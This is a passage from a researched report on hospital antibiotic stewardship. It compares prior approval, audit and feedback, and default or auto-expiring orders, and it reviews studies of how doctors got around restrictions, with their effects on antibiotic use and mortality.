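On general wards, use of the restricted drugs dropped immediately by 60 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days and continued to fall relative to the earlier trend. In intensive care, use dropped by 839 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, and the death rate did not change. The same software had already been in place for eleven years without specialist support, so the improvement came from adding that support rather than from automating the rule.

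Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis moved from strict approval to a similar arrangement in 2019, partly to avoid delays and missed orders. Any doctor could order up to 24 hours' supply of certain restricted drugs, and the software notified the stewardship team immediately. Only infectious disease specialists could order more. In *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 149 orders from the first eight months. Of the 43 provisional orders that no specialist extended, 72% met the hospital's criteria. All of the provisional orders that a specialist took over met them, as did 97% of the orders that specialists started themselves. The researchers saw no sign that doctors were placing repeated provisional orders to avoid the limit.

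Some of the delay had moved to the second day. When treatment passed from a provisional order to a specialist's, 8 of 34 patients got the next dose at least 90 minutes late, and half of those waited more than four hours. For two of the eight, staff had recorded another reason, such as a failed drip. A late second dose is probably less dangerous than a late first one, but software could warn the team before the provisional supply runs out. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the new system was safer than the old one.

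### When doctors switch to another drug

A doctor who cannot easily get one antibiotic will often order another. Giamarellou, Galani and colleagues (2023), in *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, call this "squeezing the balloon" and advise hospitals to monitor every antibiotic after restricting any of them.

Rahal and colleagues published the classic example in 1998. Their hospital restricted cephalosporins because *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections, had become resistant to them. The restriction made resistant *Klebsiella* less common, but doctors used more imipenem, a carbapenem like meropenem. More *Pseudomonas* then became resistant to imipenem, probably because of the increased use.

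Similar shifts appear in the studies above. On the Korean hospital's general wards, use of broad-spectrum drugs outside the restricted list jumped by 74 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days when the rule began. This was more than the immediate fall in restricted drugs, although the trend then turned downwards. Total antibiotic use on those wards rose slightly, from 1,066 in the year before the change to 1,104 in the year after, but in intensive care it fell from 3,945 to 3,313.

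At the Royal Melbourne, benzylpenicillin use rose from 20.7 to 28.4 defined daily doses per 1,000 bed days, and gentamicin from 30.0 to 48.3. A steward would welcome more use of benzylpenicillin because it is a narrow-spectrum drug. Gentamicin is a more doubtful substitute because it can damage the kidneys and hearing, and the hospital's dosing service had more patients to monitor.

TREAT, the program that counted future resistance against each treatment, could in principle have accounted for such a shift, because it counted resistance against the alternatives too. A restricted list is cruder. It adds a lot of time and effort to prescribing the listed drugs and none to prescribing the rest, so a doctor in a hurry has a reason to choose an unlisted drug even when it is no better for the patient or anyone else.

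### Approval compared with audit and feedback

Some hospitals have compared approval with audit and feedback. Tamma and colleagues did so at Johns Hopkins in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*. They assigned two medical teams to each method for four months, then switched each team to the other method. Antibiotic use fell in the teams that began with audit and stayed level after they switched to approval. In the other two teams, use barely changed under approval and fell once audit began. Median use was 8 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days under approval and 6 under audit.

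On the first day, 34% of patients under approval had treatment that departed from guidelines, a smaller share than under audit. By the third day, the share was smaller under audit, at 36%. The other two figures are 41% and 57%, but the study's abstract and Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016) differ on which belongs to which group. Tamma and colleagues preferred to combine the methods, and suggested that hospitals able to afford only one should choose audit.

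The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania had the opposite experience when it replaced approval with weekday audits for three common broad-spectrum drugs in 2009. Use of antibiotics active against a broad range of Gram-negative bacteria had been falling by 4.0 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month. Jenkins (2015) reports in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback* that over the next two years it rose by 0.8 each month. Use of antifungal drugs also began to rise, although they still needed approval, so Jenkins suspected that something else in the hospital had changed too.

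The difference may lie partly in what reviewers know when they look at an order. In *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019) tested both methods at four hospitals in North Carolina. Pharmacists reviewed orders soon after the first dose under one method and at about 72 hours under the other. Culture results were available for 28% of the early reviews and 53% of the later ones. Pharmacists judged 20% of the drugs inappropriate in the early reviews and 41% in the later ones, when they also recommended de-escalation more than twice as often. Early approval can prevent a bad first choice, but reviewers often have to decide before culture results are available.

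The North Carolina study was meant to test strict approval before the first dose, but the hospitals ruled this out because their leaders believed doctors would not accept it. Even under the softer rules, 31% of the doctors who answered a survey said they had at least once chosen a different antibiotic to avoid the pharmacist. The reviews took pharmacists 5 to 19 hours a week, depending on the hospital, and reached fewer than a third of eligible patients.

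Doctors' resentment is one objection to approval. *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions* (Jenkins and Tamma, 2021) raises another, arguing that approval and audit both make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing, when that responsibility should lie with the doctors who prescribe. Doctors may think less carefully about a choice if they expect someone else to catch a poor one, though a form that requires a reason, like the Royal Melbourne's, makes them do at least some of that thinking.

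### Dropping approval in Calgary

Hospitals in Calgary stopped requiring approval for some antibiotics in May 2022, when they adopted a new electronic record system and the province standardised its rules. Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, compared use of these drugs after the change with use in the previous two years and with use in Edmonton, where doctors had never needed approval. Total use rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. In a one-month pilot of audit and feedback, pharmacists saw a need to intervene for only 13 of 133 patients.

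This weakens the assumption that use will surge whenever a hospital lifts restrictions. Infectious disease teams were already following many of the Calgary patients, and doctors may have kept the habits they formed when approval was required. But the Calgary study covered only eight or nine months after the change, too few to rule out a slow rise. It also cites a study by Jang, Hwang and colleagues in which use jumped as soon as the approval requirement ended, by 41 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days on wards and 391 in intensive care.

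### How common approval is now

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them to have stewardship programs since 2017. In its 2023 requirements, it requires a hospital to fund the program's staff and information technology but doesn't specify how many staff. It emphasises either approval or audit and feedback, or both, so a hospital can comply without requiring approval for any drug.

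*Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* (Manice, Plattner and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 62 programs at US children's hospitals. Of these programs, 79% used approval, most often for carbapenems, and 94% used audit and feedback. Only 5% called approval their main method. Among the programs that used approval, 61% let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and then seek permission to continue it, much as Johns Hopkins had done in 2005. More than half of all the programs said they had too little money for staff.

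Practice differs widely between countries. In a Japanese survey summarised in *Antimicrobial stewardship implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 10.3% of hospitals required approval for broad-spectrum drugs, while 94.9% asked doctors only to notify someone. Australia's accreditation standard, in force since 2011, explicitly supports restriction and approval, according to *Antimicrobial stewardship in Australia*.

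Software has not fully replaced older methods. At a hospital in Salzburg, pharmacists check restricted drugs before releasing them, and in 2022 the wards still faxed these orders because the hospital's prescribing and dispensing programs could not exchange data. *Targeting antimicrobial restriction* (Past, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pharmacists identified a problem in 11.7% of 3,897 prescriptions that year. The work took a quarter of one full-time post.

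South Korea has gone furthest towards a national system. In November 2024 it began paying hospitals to run stewardship programs, and 78 of the 170 eligible hospitals joined in the first year. *First Year Implementation and Performance* (Jeong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these hospitals handled 571,197 requests for restricted antibiotics and approved 90.2% of them. Approval rates at individual hospitals ranged from 42.9% to 100%.

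A high approval rate may mean that doctors request restricted drugs only when they have good reason to, in which case the rule is discouraging unjustified requests before review. It may also mean that reviewers are too busy to refuse. Hospitals could distinguish between these explanations by having independent specialists judge a sample of approved requests and checking whether total antibiotic use falls. Jeong and colleagues considered it too early to judge the pilot's effect on antibiotic use or resistance.

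## How clinicians worked around restrictions, 1998 to 2026

An approval requirement relies on information from the doctors it restricts. A doctor who wants a restricted drug can change when they place the order, which diagnosis they record or what they tell the reviewer.

Researchers have looked for four kinds of workaround. Doctors can wait for the hours when they don't need approval. They can relabel the case with a reason that satisfies the rule, or misreport facts such as culture results to the reviewer. They can also move the prescription to a place where the rule does not apply, such as the list of drugs a patient takes home.

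Hospital records rarely show whether a doctor meant to get around a restriction. If a patient with mild pneumonia is recorded as having severe pneumonia, the doctor may have lied to avoid calling for approval, clicked the wrong line or sincerely judged the case to be severe. All three get the patient the restricted drug and look the same in an audit.

### An outbreak on paper

The University of Virginia Hospital started an antibiotic control program in May 1998. That month, its recorded rate of hospital-acquired infections rose by 30% and stayed high for the rest of the year. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) describes an extensive investigation that found no real outbreak.

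The extra infections affected all four major body sites and occurred on the adult medical and surgical wards where the program operated. The increase began months before antibiotic use changed much, so a lack of treatment could not have caused it. The nurses who counted infections also relied more often on a doctor's diagnosis and less often on specific clinical criteria. Calfee and colleagues concluded that doctors had lowered their threshold for recording an infection to justify the antibiotics they were already prescribing.

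*Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (Hospital Infection Control, 2000), an early account, reports that the infection rate rose 30%, from 11 to 14.3 per 1,000 patient-days. The number of infections rose by only 17%, from 146 to 171 a month. The rate rose faster because the hospital was admitting fewer patients and keeping them for less time, which reduced the number of patient-days. Calfee attributed about half of the rise in the rate to this reduction, so changed documentation can explain only the other half.

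The program required doctors to document an infection as the reason for an antibiotic. Calfee believed doctors had always treated "gray zone" patients, who had a fever or other worrying symptoms but no clear infection, and now had to name the infection they suspected. Reports of infections with no identified germ roughly doubled, which fits this explanation. But the evidence about motive is circumstantial, and a doctor who wrote "pneumonia" for a feverish patient may have believed the diagnosis.

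The change also made unreliable a measure the hospital used for another purpose. Anyone judging the program by these records would have concluded that most of the antibiotics were justified and that the wards had become more dangerous.

### False reasons chosen from a menu

*Redesign of computerized decision support to improve antimicrobial prescribing* (Baysari, Del Gigante and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence of deliberate relabelling, from a 320-bed teaching hospital in Sydney. Doctors there could order certain antibiotics freely for listed reasons but had to contact a stewardship doctor for any other use. The order entry system prompted doctors for the reason and accepted whatever they entered.

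In late 2013, pharmacists compared the reasons entered for orders with the patients' notes and found that they matched in 63% of the orders they could check. For about half of the drugs, the hospital then replaced the alert with ready-made orders that already contained an approved reason. By early 2015, the match rate had fallen from 58% to 38% for those drugs and from 80% to 77% for the others, although the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Prescribing did not improve either.

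Some doctors typed nonsense such as "fsdf" to get past the alert. "As a junior doctor you do try to game the system," one junior doctor said. In interviews, doctors said they looked for the right dose, paid little attention to the reason attached to it, and believed nobody checked. Finding the stewardship doctor took time, and junior doctors feared a reprimand from the senior who had told them to prescribe the drug.

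Others described mistakes. Some drugs had as many as 20 ready-made orders, and doctors clicked the wrong one. Each extra reason on a drug's list lowered the odds of an accurate entry by 9%. The interviews show that both deception and error occurred, but a sample of eleven doctors, ten of them junior, is too small to show how common each was. Doctors also saw some false entries as a way to get patients the right treatment. One said they would never prescribe something they thought inappropriate, which suggests disagreement with the rule as well as impatience.

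More recent checks elsewhere have found much better accuracy. In June 2024, the Cleveland Clinic health system added a hard stop that requires doctors to choose the source of the infection. Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use*, compared 500 randomly chosen orders with the patients' charts and found a match in 95%. Doctors typed their own answer in only 3% of orders, and the researchers found no sign that doctors did this to get around the question.

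In *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking*, Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024) report that the reason entered for an antibiotic order matched the charted diagnosis in 95.2% of 644 visits to walk-in clinics run by Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Another four orders had no reason because doctors had used saved "favourite" orders that predated the new field. A gap in the software upgrade explains these omissions, so they are not evidence that the doctors were dishonest.

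The most likely explanation for the contrast is that a false answer saved doctors a call in Sydney, while the Cleveland Clinic and Vanderbilt used the answers for tracking, so a true one caused doctors no inconvenience. The Cleveland Clinic's categories were also broad, such as "respiratory" or "urinary", which made them easier to get right than a specific approved use. A match with the chart is reassuring only if the chart is accurate, and the events in Virginia give some reason to doubt that.

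### Waiting until 10 pm

At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, doctors needed approval for restricted antibiotics only between 8 am and 10 pm. In *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007) tested whether some doctors waited until after 10 pm to order these drugs, a practice the researchers called "stealth dosing". Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 pm, compared with 49.9% at other times.

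They then checked whether treatment continued once the program reopened the next day.

| Restricted treatment continued the next day | Ordered 9 to 10 pm | Ordered 10 to 11 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients | 98.1% | 60.0% |
| Other patients | 84.2% | 70.8% |

LaRosa and colleagues concluded that doctors were waiting until screening ended at 10 pm to order restricted drugs, and that the late orders were more likely to be unnecessary or to conflict with guidelines. Their figures support the second conclusion better than the first. Stewards had already screened the 9 pm orders, so they were likely to let those drugs continue, but nobody had screened the later orders. Stewards would have let fewer of the later drugs continue even if every doctor had ordered the drug as soon as the patient seemed to need it. The higher share of restricted drugs after 10 pm is better evidence of delay, but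 it may include new cases in which a steward would have suggested something else.

Order times also don't show a doctor's motive. Valerie Vaughn, a hospital doctor at the University of Michigan who studies antibiotic use, noted in Today's Hospitalist's *Doctors gone wild* (2019) that the Pennsylvania doctors may have wanted to avoid the work of getting approval or may have disagreed with the restrictions. If a doctor did wait, the patient went without the preferred drug in the meantime.

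Duke University Hospital offered a more direct test. It had required approval at all hours, then began to let doctors start meropenem and micafungin, an antifungal drug, without approval between 11 pm and 7 am. In *Effect of Loosening Overnight Restrictions on Antimicrobial Starts*, Yarrington, Wrenn and colleagues examined 1,728 new courses over 61 weeks.

The overnight share of these orders rose from about 13% to 17%, with the increase falling between 1 am and 5 am. Orders that doctors had held back would be expected soon after 11 pm, so Yarrington and colleagues concluded that no such "stealth dosing" had occurred. Total orders did not jump but began to climb slowly, a trend that was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed one unusual week. Large weekly swings and the arrival of COVID-19 limited what they could conclude from the data.

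Smith and colleagues likewise found no gaming of the 24-hour provisional orders at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. But doctors there ordered the restricted drugs only about 14 times a month, so occasional abuse would be hard to spot.

Texas Children's Hospital has allowed one overnight dose of meropenem without approval since November 2023. In *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital* (2026), Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi counted 56 overnight courses in ten and a half months, six of which broke the rule by including more than one dose. Nearly half were for children with a history of resistant bacteria that called for meropenem. The review measured compliance with the one-dose limit but did not test whether doctors had delayed orders until overnight to avoid needing approval.

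These findings show that leaving restrictions unenforced overnight does not necessarily lead to widespread evasion. They do not refute the Pennsylvania study, which covered a wider range of drugs at a different hospital more than a decade earlier.

### Wrong facts on the telephone

Callers often gave reviewers at the University of Pennsylvania wrong information. In *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, Linkin, Paris and colleagues (2006) compared what callers had said with the patients' medical records and found a clinically important inaccuracy in 39% of calls, for example about which antibiotics the patient was already taking.

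The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high in calls from surgical teams, and about twice as high when a trainee infectious disease specialist answered instead of a pharmacist. If most callers had been lying, it is not obvious why it would matter who answered, unless callers expected pharmacists to check. Comparing the calls with the record can show that a statement was wrong, but not whether the caller lied or misremembered a result.

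*Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2007), a follow-up study, tested whether the errors affected the advice. Linkin, Fishman and colleagues summarised 200 cases from the medical records and asked an expert panel to judge the stewards' advice. The panel reached agreement on 163 cases. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high when the caller had given inaccurate information, and 7.5 times as high when the caller had given wrong microbiology results, such as which germ had grown. Panellists most often objected that the patient had not needed an antimicrobial at all.

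The association between errors and worse advice may not be causal, because complicated cases may produce more of both. A causal link is plausible for microbiology errors, however, since a reviewer who hears the wrong culture result will tend to approve the wrong drug, whether the error was honest or deliberate.

### Prescriptions that move to discharge

Most approval requirements cover drugs given in the hospital but not those that patients take home. In *The Association of Antibiotic Stewardship With Fluoroquinolone Prescribing in Michigan Hospitals*, Vaughn, Gandhi and colleagues (2019) followed 11,748 patients with pneumonia or bacteria in their urine at 48 hospitals. Fourteen of the hospitals used approval requirements, audit and feedback, or both to limit fluoroquinolones, a group of broad-spectrum drugs that includes ciprofloxacin.

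At the 14 hospitals that limited fluoroquinolones, about 19% of patients received one during their stay, compared with 38% elsewhere. But 15.6% first received one at discharge, compared with 8.4% elsewhere, which offset more than a third of the difference. Total use was still lower at the 14 hospitals, at 2,282 days of treatment per 1,000 patients compared with 3,096 elsewhere.

Some doctors may have waited until discharge to prescribe fluoroquinolones and so avoid the restriction, but other explanations are possible. Fluoroquinolones are cheap tablets that work well on their own, so they suit patients going home. Vaughn also blamed a lack of guidance on discharge prescribing and told Infectious Disease News (2019) that programs were not monitoring those prescriptions. The study compared different hospitals at the same time, so it cannot show that doctors moved any particular prescription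 from the hospital stay to discharge.

### Missing paperwork

When an audit finds orders without approval, the cause may be poor record-keeping. In *Stealth Stewardship*, Kim, Greenfield and colleagues (2023) reviewed 179 orders for restricted drugs over three months at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital and found no documented approval for 43 of them, or 24%. In 20 of those cases, infectious disease doctors were already seeing the patient. In another 16, treatment had run past the approved period. The other seven involved drugs that the patients took at home or that stewards had approved during an earlier admission.

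Kim and colleagues blamed staff turnover, frequent handovers and too little teaching about the rule. The audit left out orders placed overnight, when the rule did not apply, so it could not have detected stealth dosing.

At Thong Nhat Hospital in Vietnam, pharmacists must review a form before a patient receives a restricted drug, except in emergencies and outside working hours. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems at A National Hospital*, found that 20.3% of 473 forms broke this procedure. The main problem was lateness, as doctors sent 58 forms after the patient had received the drug. They did not submit another 38 online. When a form is late, the pharmacist can only review a drug that has already been given, whether the doctor was evading the rule or just busy.

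### Safeguards and their limits

Software can take culture results, current drugs and kidney function directly from the patient's record, as the program at LDS Hospital did. Doing so would prevent many of the errors in the Pennsylvania calls, including the microbiology errors most closely linked to bad advice. Where clinicians still get approval by telephone, the reviewer can open the record during the call.

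The patient's record is less useful for checking the reason for treatment, because the doctor who wants the drug usually writes that too. If the software accepts any diagnosis of pneumonia, doctors can meet the requirement by diagnosing pneumonia more freely, as in Virginia. Requiring an X-ray finding or a laboratory result makes this harder, but some patients need treatment before either is available, and others have infections that tests miss.

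Hospitals can also check a sample of stated reasons against the notes and tell doctors what they find. Even occasional checks might help, since the Sydney doctors believed that nobody looked. But the checks take skilled staff time, and pharmacists could not make the comparison for more than a third of the Sydney orders because the reason was missing from the system, the notes or both.

Allowing the first dose without approval removes much of the incentive to wait or lie, provided that someone reviews the order the next day. It also leads to some unnecessary doses, which can cause harm. Vaughn and colleagues cite evidence that one to three days of a fluoroquinolone can double the risk of *C. difficile* infection.

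Hospitals have to count prescriptions that move elsewhere in order to catch them. The national system to which US hospitals report antibiotic use left out discharge prescriptions at the time of the Michigan study, so a hospital could look successful while some of its prescribing shifted to discharge, where it wasn't counted. Some hospitals have pharmacists review these prescriptions before patients leave. Vaughn was introducing a checklist at the University of Michigan in which the pharmacist first asks how sure the doctor is that the patient still has an infection.

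These checks don't settle honest disagreements about treatment. At Thong Nhat, pharmacists recommended a different antibiotic 14 times and doctors accepted the change only twice, but at least they refused openly. A menu with no option for doubt or disagreement pushes doctors towards a false answer. The Cleveland Clinic's menu included "source unknown", which doctors chose for 10% of orders. If the answer decides whether the patient gets the drug, however, use of such an option needs to be reviewed promptly, or it will become the easiest way around the rule.

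## Default durations, preselected order sets and automatic stop orders

A default is the setting that applies unless the prescriber changes it. An approval form is an obstacle to ordering a drug, so prescribers have a reason to work around it. They have much less reason to work around a default, because they can usually change it if they disagree.

Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort, and a doctor who does so may have to defend the choice later. A prefilled duration also looks like a recommendation, since somebody at the hospital presumably chose it. In *Think twice*, Jones, Butler and colleagues (2016) explain the effect using a common psychological distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Overloaded people rely on the fast kind, so a busy doctor tends to choose the option that needs the least thought.

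| Design | What the prescriber sees | If nobody changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled duration | An order with "5 days" already in the box | The patient gets a five-day course |
| Preselected order set | A form for one condition, with the guideline drugs and doses already ticked | The patient gets the guideline treatment |
| Automatic stop order | An order with an expiry time, sometimes with a warning beforehand | The drug stops |

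### Prefilled durations

The simplest design changes only the default length of a prescription. Five US emergency departments reset it to five days for every oral antimicrobial they prescribed at discharge. Chandler, Cubillos and colleagues (2026) report in *Defaults by Design* that the average supply fell from 7.9 days in 2022 to 6.9 in 2023, which saved about 36,000 days of antibiotics. About 18% of patients returned to an emergency department within 30 days in both years. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have contributed to the drop in supply. The average also stayed almost two days above the default, so doctors must have overridden it often.

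Much of the other research concerns middle-ear infections, which account for 24% of children's antibiotic prescriptions, according to *Cost to implement an outpatient stewardship intervention for acute otitis media (AOM)*. US guidelines recommend ten days of treatment for children under two and a shorter course for older ones, but many older children still get ten days.

*Increasing Guideline-Concordant Durations of Antibiotic Therapy for Acute Otitis Media* (2021) compared two ways of getting clinicians to prescribe five-day courses for older children. Six family medicine clinics changed only their electronic records, and the share of five-day courses rose from 14.4% to 63.8%. Three paediatric clinics also taught their clinicians and gave them feedback on their own prescribing, and their share rose from 10.6% to 85.2%. Treatment failures and recurrences did not change in either group. The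 study did not randomise the clinics, but the software change alone seems to account for much of the improvement.

Offering a short course seems to be less effective than preselecting it. *Increasing Short-Course Treatment of Acute Otitis Media* (2025) reports that one-click buttons for short courses had no effect when a large paediatric network added them to its prescription forms. The share of short courses doubled to about 60% only after the network added ready-made short-course orders, teaching and personal feedback. Boton, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied a redesign of the order forms for 13 common antibiotics at NYU Langone Health, where buttons did slightly better. The default for amoxicillin stayed at ten days, but five-day prescriptions rose by 5.5 percentage points once the form had a button for them. Average duration changed little for all 13 drugs, and the largest fall was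 0.82 days, for cefadroxil.

Software can also set a default duration based on the child's age. *Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing Duration in Children* (Mason, Slovin and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,382 prescriptions at a children's hospital in Delaware. Clinicians wrote about a third of them through an order panel with age-based defaults. For children aged two or older, 85.2% of the panel's prescriptions had the recommended length, compared with 26.4% of the others. This comparison probably overstates the panel's effect, because clinicians who already favoured short courses had more reason to use it. Just after the panel's launch, clinicians lengthened many of the defaults. The results improved once the hospital explained where the default durations came from, so at least some clinicians were judging the default before accepting it.

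A shorter default duration doesn't prevent unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. Emergency and urgent care centres in Colorado adopted an order set that preselected five days of antibiotics for older children with ear infections. Dimo, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *A Quality Improvement Endeavor to Improve Antibiotic Prescribing for Children*, report that courses of five days or fewer rose from 3% to 83% in this age group. But throughout the study, 88% to 93% of children with an ear infection got an antibiotic, although 60% to 75% of these infections clear up without one. An order set that starts with an antibiotic can shorten the course, but it would also have to offer watchful waiting to prompt doctors to consider not treating.

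A hospital can also leave the duration field blank and require the doctor to fill it in. Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this for all hospitalised children in May 2022. *Requiring durations of therapy at the time of antibiotic order entry* (Wright, Gillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that antibiotic use on empiric orders fell from 154 to 119 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. Doctors were given no recommended length, so the drop suggests that some courses run long because nobody has decided when they should end.

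### Order sets for pneumonia and surgery

At a 450-bed hospital in Kalamazoo, Michigan, doctors who searched for pneumonia found an order set with five days of ceftriaxone and three of azithromycin, with both stop dates filled in. It included a note to count doses given in the emergency department toward the total. *Impact of order set implementation on appropriate treatment of community-acquired pneumonia (CAP)* (Pham, Stein and Worden, 2025) compared 118 patients treated before the order set was introduced with 118 treated after. The share whose treatment followed the guideline in drug, dose and duration rose from 5.9% to 35.6%.

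Duration accounted for most of the improvement, since doctors had already chosen a suitable drug for 82.2% of patients. Pharmacists also adjusted orders for nearly twice as many patients in the second period, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the form. The share of patients readmitted within 90 days rose from 15.3% to 26.3%. The researchers attributed this to other illnesses, because readmissions for pneumonia had not increased, and the later patients were older. This explanation is plausible, but the study was too small to rule out harm.

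Excess treatment during the hospital stay fell from 37.3% of patients to 16.1%. Discharge prescriptions still made the course too long for 44.1% of patients, down from 55.9%, because the stop date on a hospital order does not apply to tablets taken at home. This problem is common. *Antimicrobial Stewardship at Transitions of Care to Outpatient Settings* cites a teaching hospital where 71% of discharge prescriptions ran longer than guidelines recommend.

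A Connecticut health system introduced an order set for pneumonia across 92 primary care clinics and 39 urgent care centres. The form highlighted suitable drugs according to the patient's other illnesses, and staff promoted it with a two-minute video. Asempa, Ackley and colleagues (2025), in *An antibiotic stewardship initiative focused on community-acquired bacterial pneumonia*, found that the share of patients who got a recommended treatment fell from 33.3% to 28.0% after its introduction. More patients with no chronic illness got two antibiotics when the guideline called for one. The form may not have caused the decline, because patients treated after its introduction were younger and came in a severe influenza season. But nobody reviewed the clinicians' choices or gave them feedback, whereas pharmacists in Kalamazoo followed up when doctors did not use the form there.

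An order set also has no effect unless doctors open it. Doctors in Kalamazoo used theirs for 66.1% of patients, but earlier studies of similar forms reported usage rates of only 4% to 21%.

For surgery, the order set mainly has to stop antibiotics on time. Surgeons give them around an operation to prevent infection, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Antibiotic Stewardship* (2014) describes mistakenly continuing them afterwards as common. A US quality measure required hospitals to stop these drugs within 24 hours of most operations. An order set can include that limit, so a surgeon who suspects an infection has to write a separate order to treat it.

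### Orders that expire and reminders that do not

Hospitals differ in how strictly they apply automatic stop orders. In *Provision of Microbiology, Infection Services and Antimicrobial Stewardship in Intensive Care*, a survey of units in England and Wales, 64% of respondents said their empiric prescriptions had a time limit, and 20% said only some did. Some units set a review date but no stop date, so the drug continues if nobody does the review.

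The West Los Angeles Veterans Affairs hospital had required specialist approval to continue vancomycin or piperacillin-tazobactam beyond three days, because doctors often overprescribed both. It replaced the approval call with a short electronic note in which the team recorded why the patient still needed the drug, which made stopping easier than continuing. In focus groups two weeks later, doctors told Jones and colleagues that the note made them "think twice". One had stopped a drug because it seemed unnecessary and the form was not worth the trouble. Another said that knowing someone was tracking vancomycin "made me not want to use it". Stewards hope for decisions like the first doctor's, but the second doctor's reluctance could just as easily deprive a patient who needs the drug.

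The University of Tokyo Hospital chose reminders that do not stop the drug automatically. From September 2021, pharmacists posted a message in a patient's record after seven days of piperacillin-tazobactam and another after 14. This took them about 15 minutes each weekday. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a 7-Day and 14-Day Antibiotic Time-Out Reminder Alert (TORA)*, found that use fell immediately by about one day of therapy per 100 patient-days, with no clear change in the trend afterwards. Courses of 14 days or more fell from 15.0% of the total to 10.3%. Doctors did not noticeably switch to carbapenems or quinolones, and about 8% of patients died within 30 days both before and after the reminders began.

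Courses of seven days or more also became slightly less common, although the first reminder appeared only after day seven. Doctors may have begun reviewing treatment earlier, or something else may have changed. The 1,208-bed hospital sent only about 2.3 reminders per weekday, so a hospital that sends many more may not get the same response.

### The Antibiotic Review Kit trial

Under long-standing English guidance, hospital doctors were to start antibiotics promptly and review them at 48 to 72 hours. They mostly did the reviews, but in 2017 they stopped fewer than 10% of prescriptions at that point, although studies suggested that 20% to 30% could safely be stopped. One obstacle was that the reviewing doctor often did not know how sure the prescribing doctor had been.

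The Antibiotic Review Kit (ARK) had the first doctor label the risk of infection "possible" or "probable" on the prescription. At 48 to 72 hours, a doctor either stopped the drug or "finalised" the prescription, which required a clear reason to continue. The kit also included online training, regular audit and feedback, and a leaflet for patients.

*Antibiotic review kit for hospitals (ARK-Hospital)* reports the trial, which followed 39 UK hospital organisations. Three were pilot sites, and the researchers randomised the starting dates of the others between February 2018 and July 1, 2019. They estimated how antibiotic use and deaths changed in each organisation after its start date, then pooled the results. They excluded another seven organisations that withdrew after randomisation but before starting.

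In 21 of the organisations, a prescription ended at 72 hours unless someone revised it. Another nine highlighted the need for a decision but did not stop the drug, and nine did neither. Most of the organisations still prescribed on paper. In *COVID-19 Mixed Impact on Hospital Antimicrobial Stewardship Activities*, a staff member recalls having to rewrite the prescription on the patient's chart to continue it beyond 72 hours.

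Antibiotic use per admission barely changed at first, but its yearly trend was then 4.8% lower than before the kit (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 9.1%). In a hospital where use had been rising by 2% a year, it would now fall by about 3% a year. The share of reviewed prescriptions that doctors stopped rose only from 12.7% to 16.2%, and doctors applied the labels to about half of the audited prescriptions. Carbapenem use, a small part of the total, grew faster than before.

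Among 7.16 million admissions, the odds of death within 30 days fell by 2.7% when the kit was introduced, then rose by 3.0% a year relative to the earlier trend. Either change could have been due to chance. Because 4.4% of patients died within 30 days, a 3% increase would mean about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 admissions after a year. The trial was meant to rule out a relative increase of 5%, but the confidence interval for the yearly change extends to 6.2%.

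ACP Hospitalist's *Stewardship project in U.K. hospitals reduced average antibiotic dose duration* (2022) reports that the researchers attributed the later rise in mortality to the pandemic. When they excluded admissions from March 2020 onwards, 30-day mortality fell by 0.9% a year, with an uncertainty interval from a 4.0% fall to a 2.4% rise. If undertreatment were killing patients, deaths would probably have increased more in the organisations that cut antibiotics most, but they did not. Some clinicians had feared that automatic expiry would do harm, but mortality trends were better where prescriptions expired than elsewhere. That comparison is weak evidence because the organisations chose the design themselves.

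The pandemic remains the most likely explanation for the rise in deaths, but every organisation was using the kit by the time the pandemic began, so none remained to show what would have happened without it. In early results, deaths within 90 days rose by 3.9% a year (0.5% to 7.4%) when all admissions were included, and by 3.2% a year (a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 8.2%) when those from the pandemic were excluded. The second figure is not statistically significant, mainly because its interval is wider. The trial makes a large harm unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

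### Seven days of carbapenems in Trieste

Two internal medicine wards at a hospital in Trieste, Italy, had kept carbapenems and fluoroquinolones in stock for any doctor to use. From November 2024, the pharmacy dispensed them for named patients instead, supplying at most seven days of treatment. Doctors could start treatment without permission, and pharmacists helped them review it on days three and five. An infectious disease specialist had to reassess the patient before the pharmacy would supply more.

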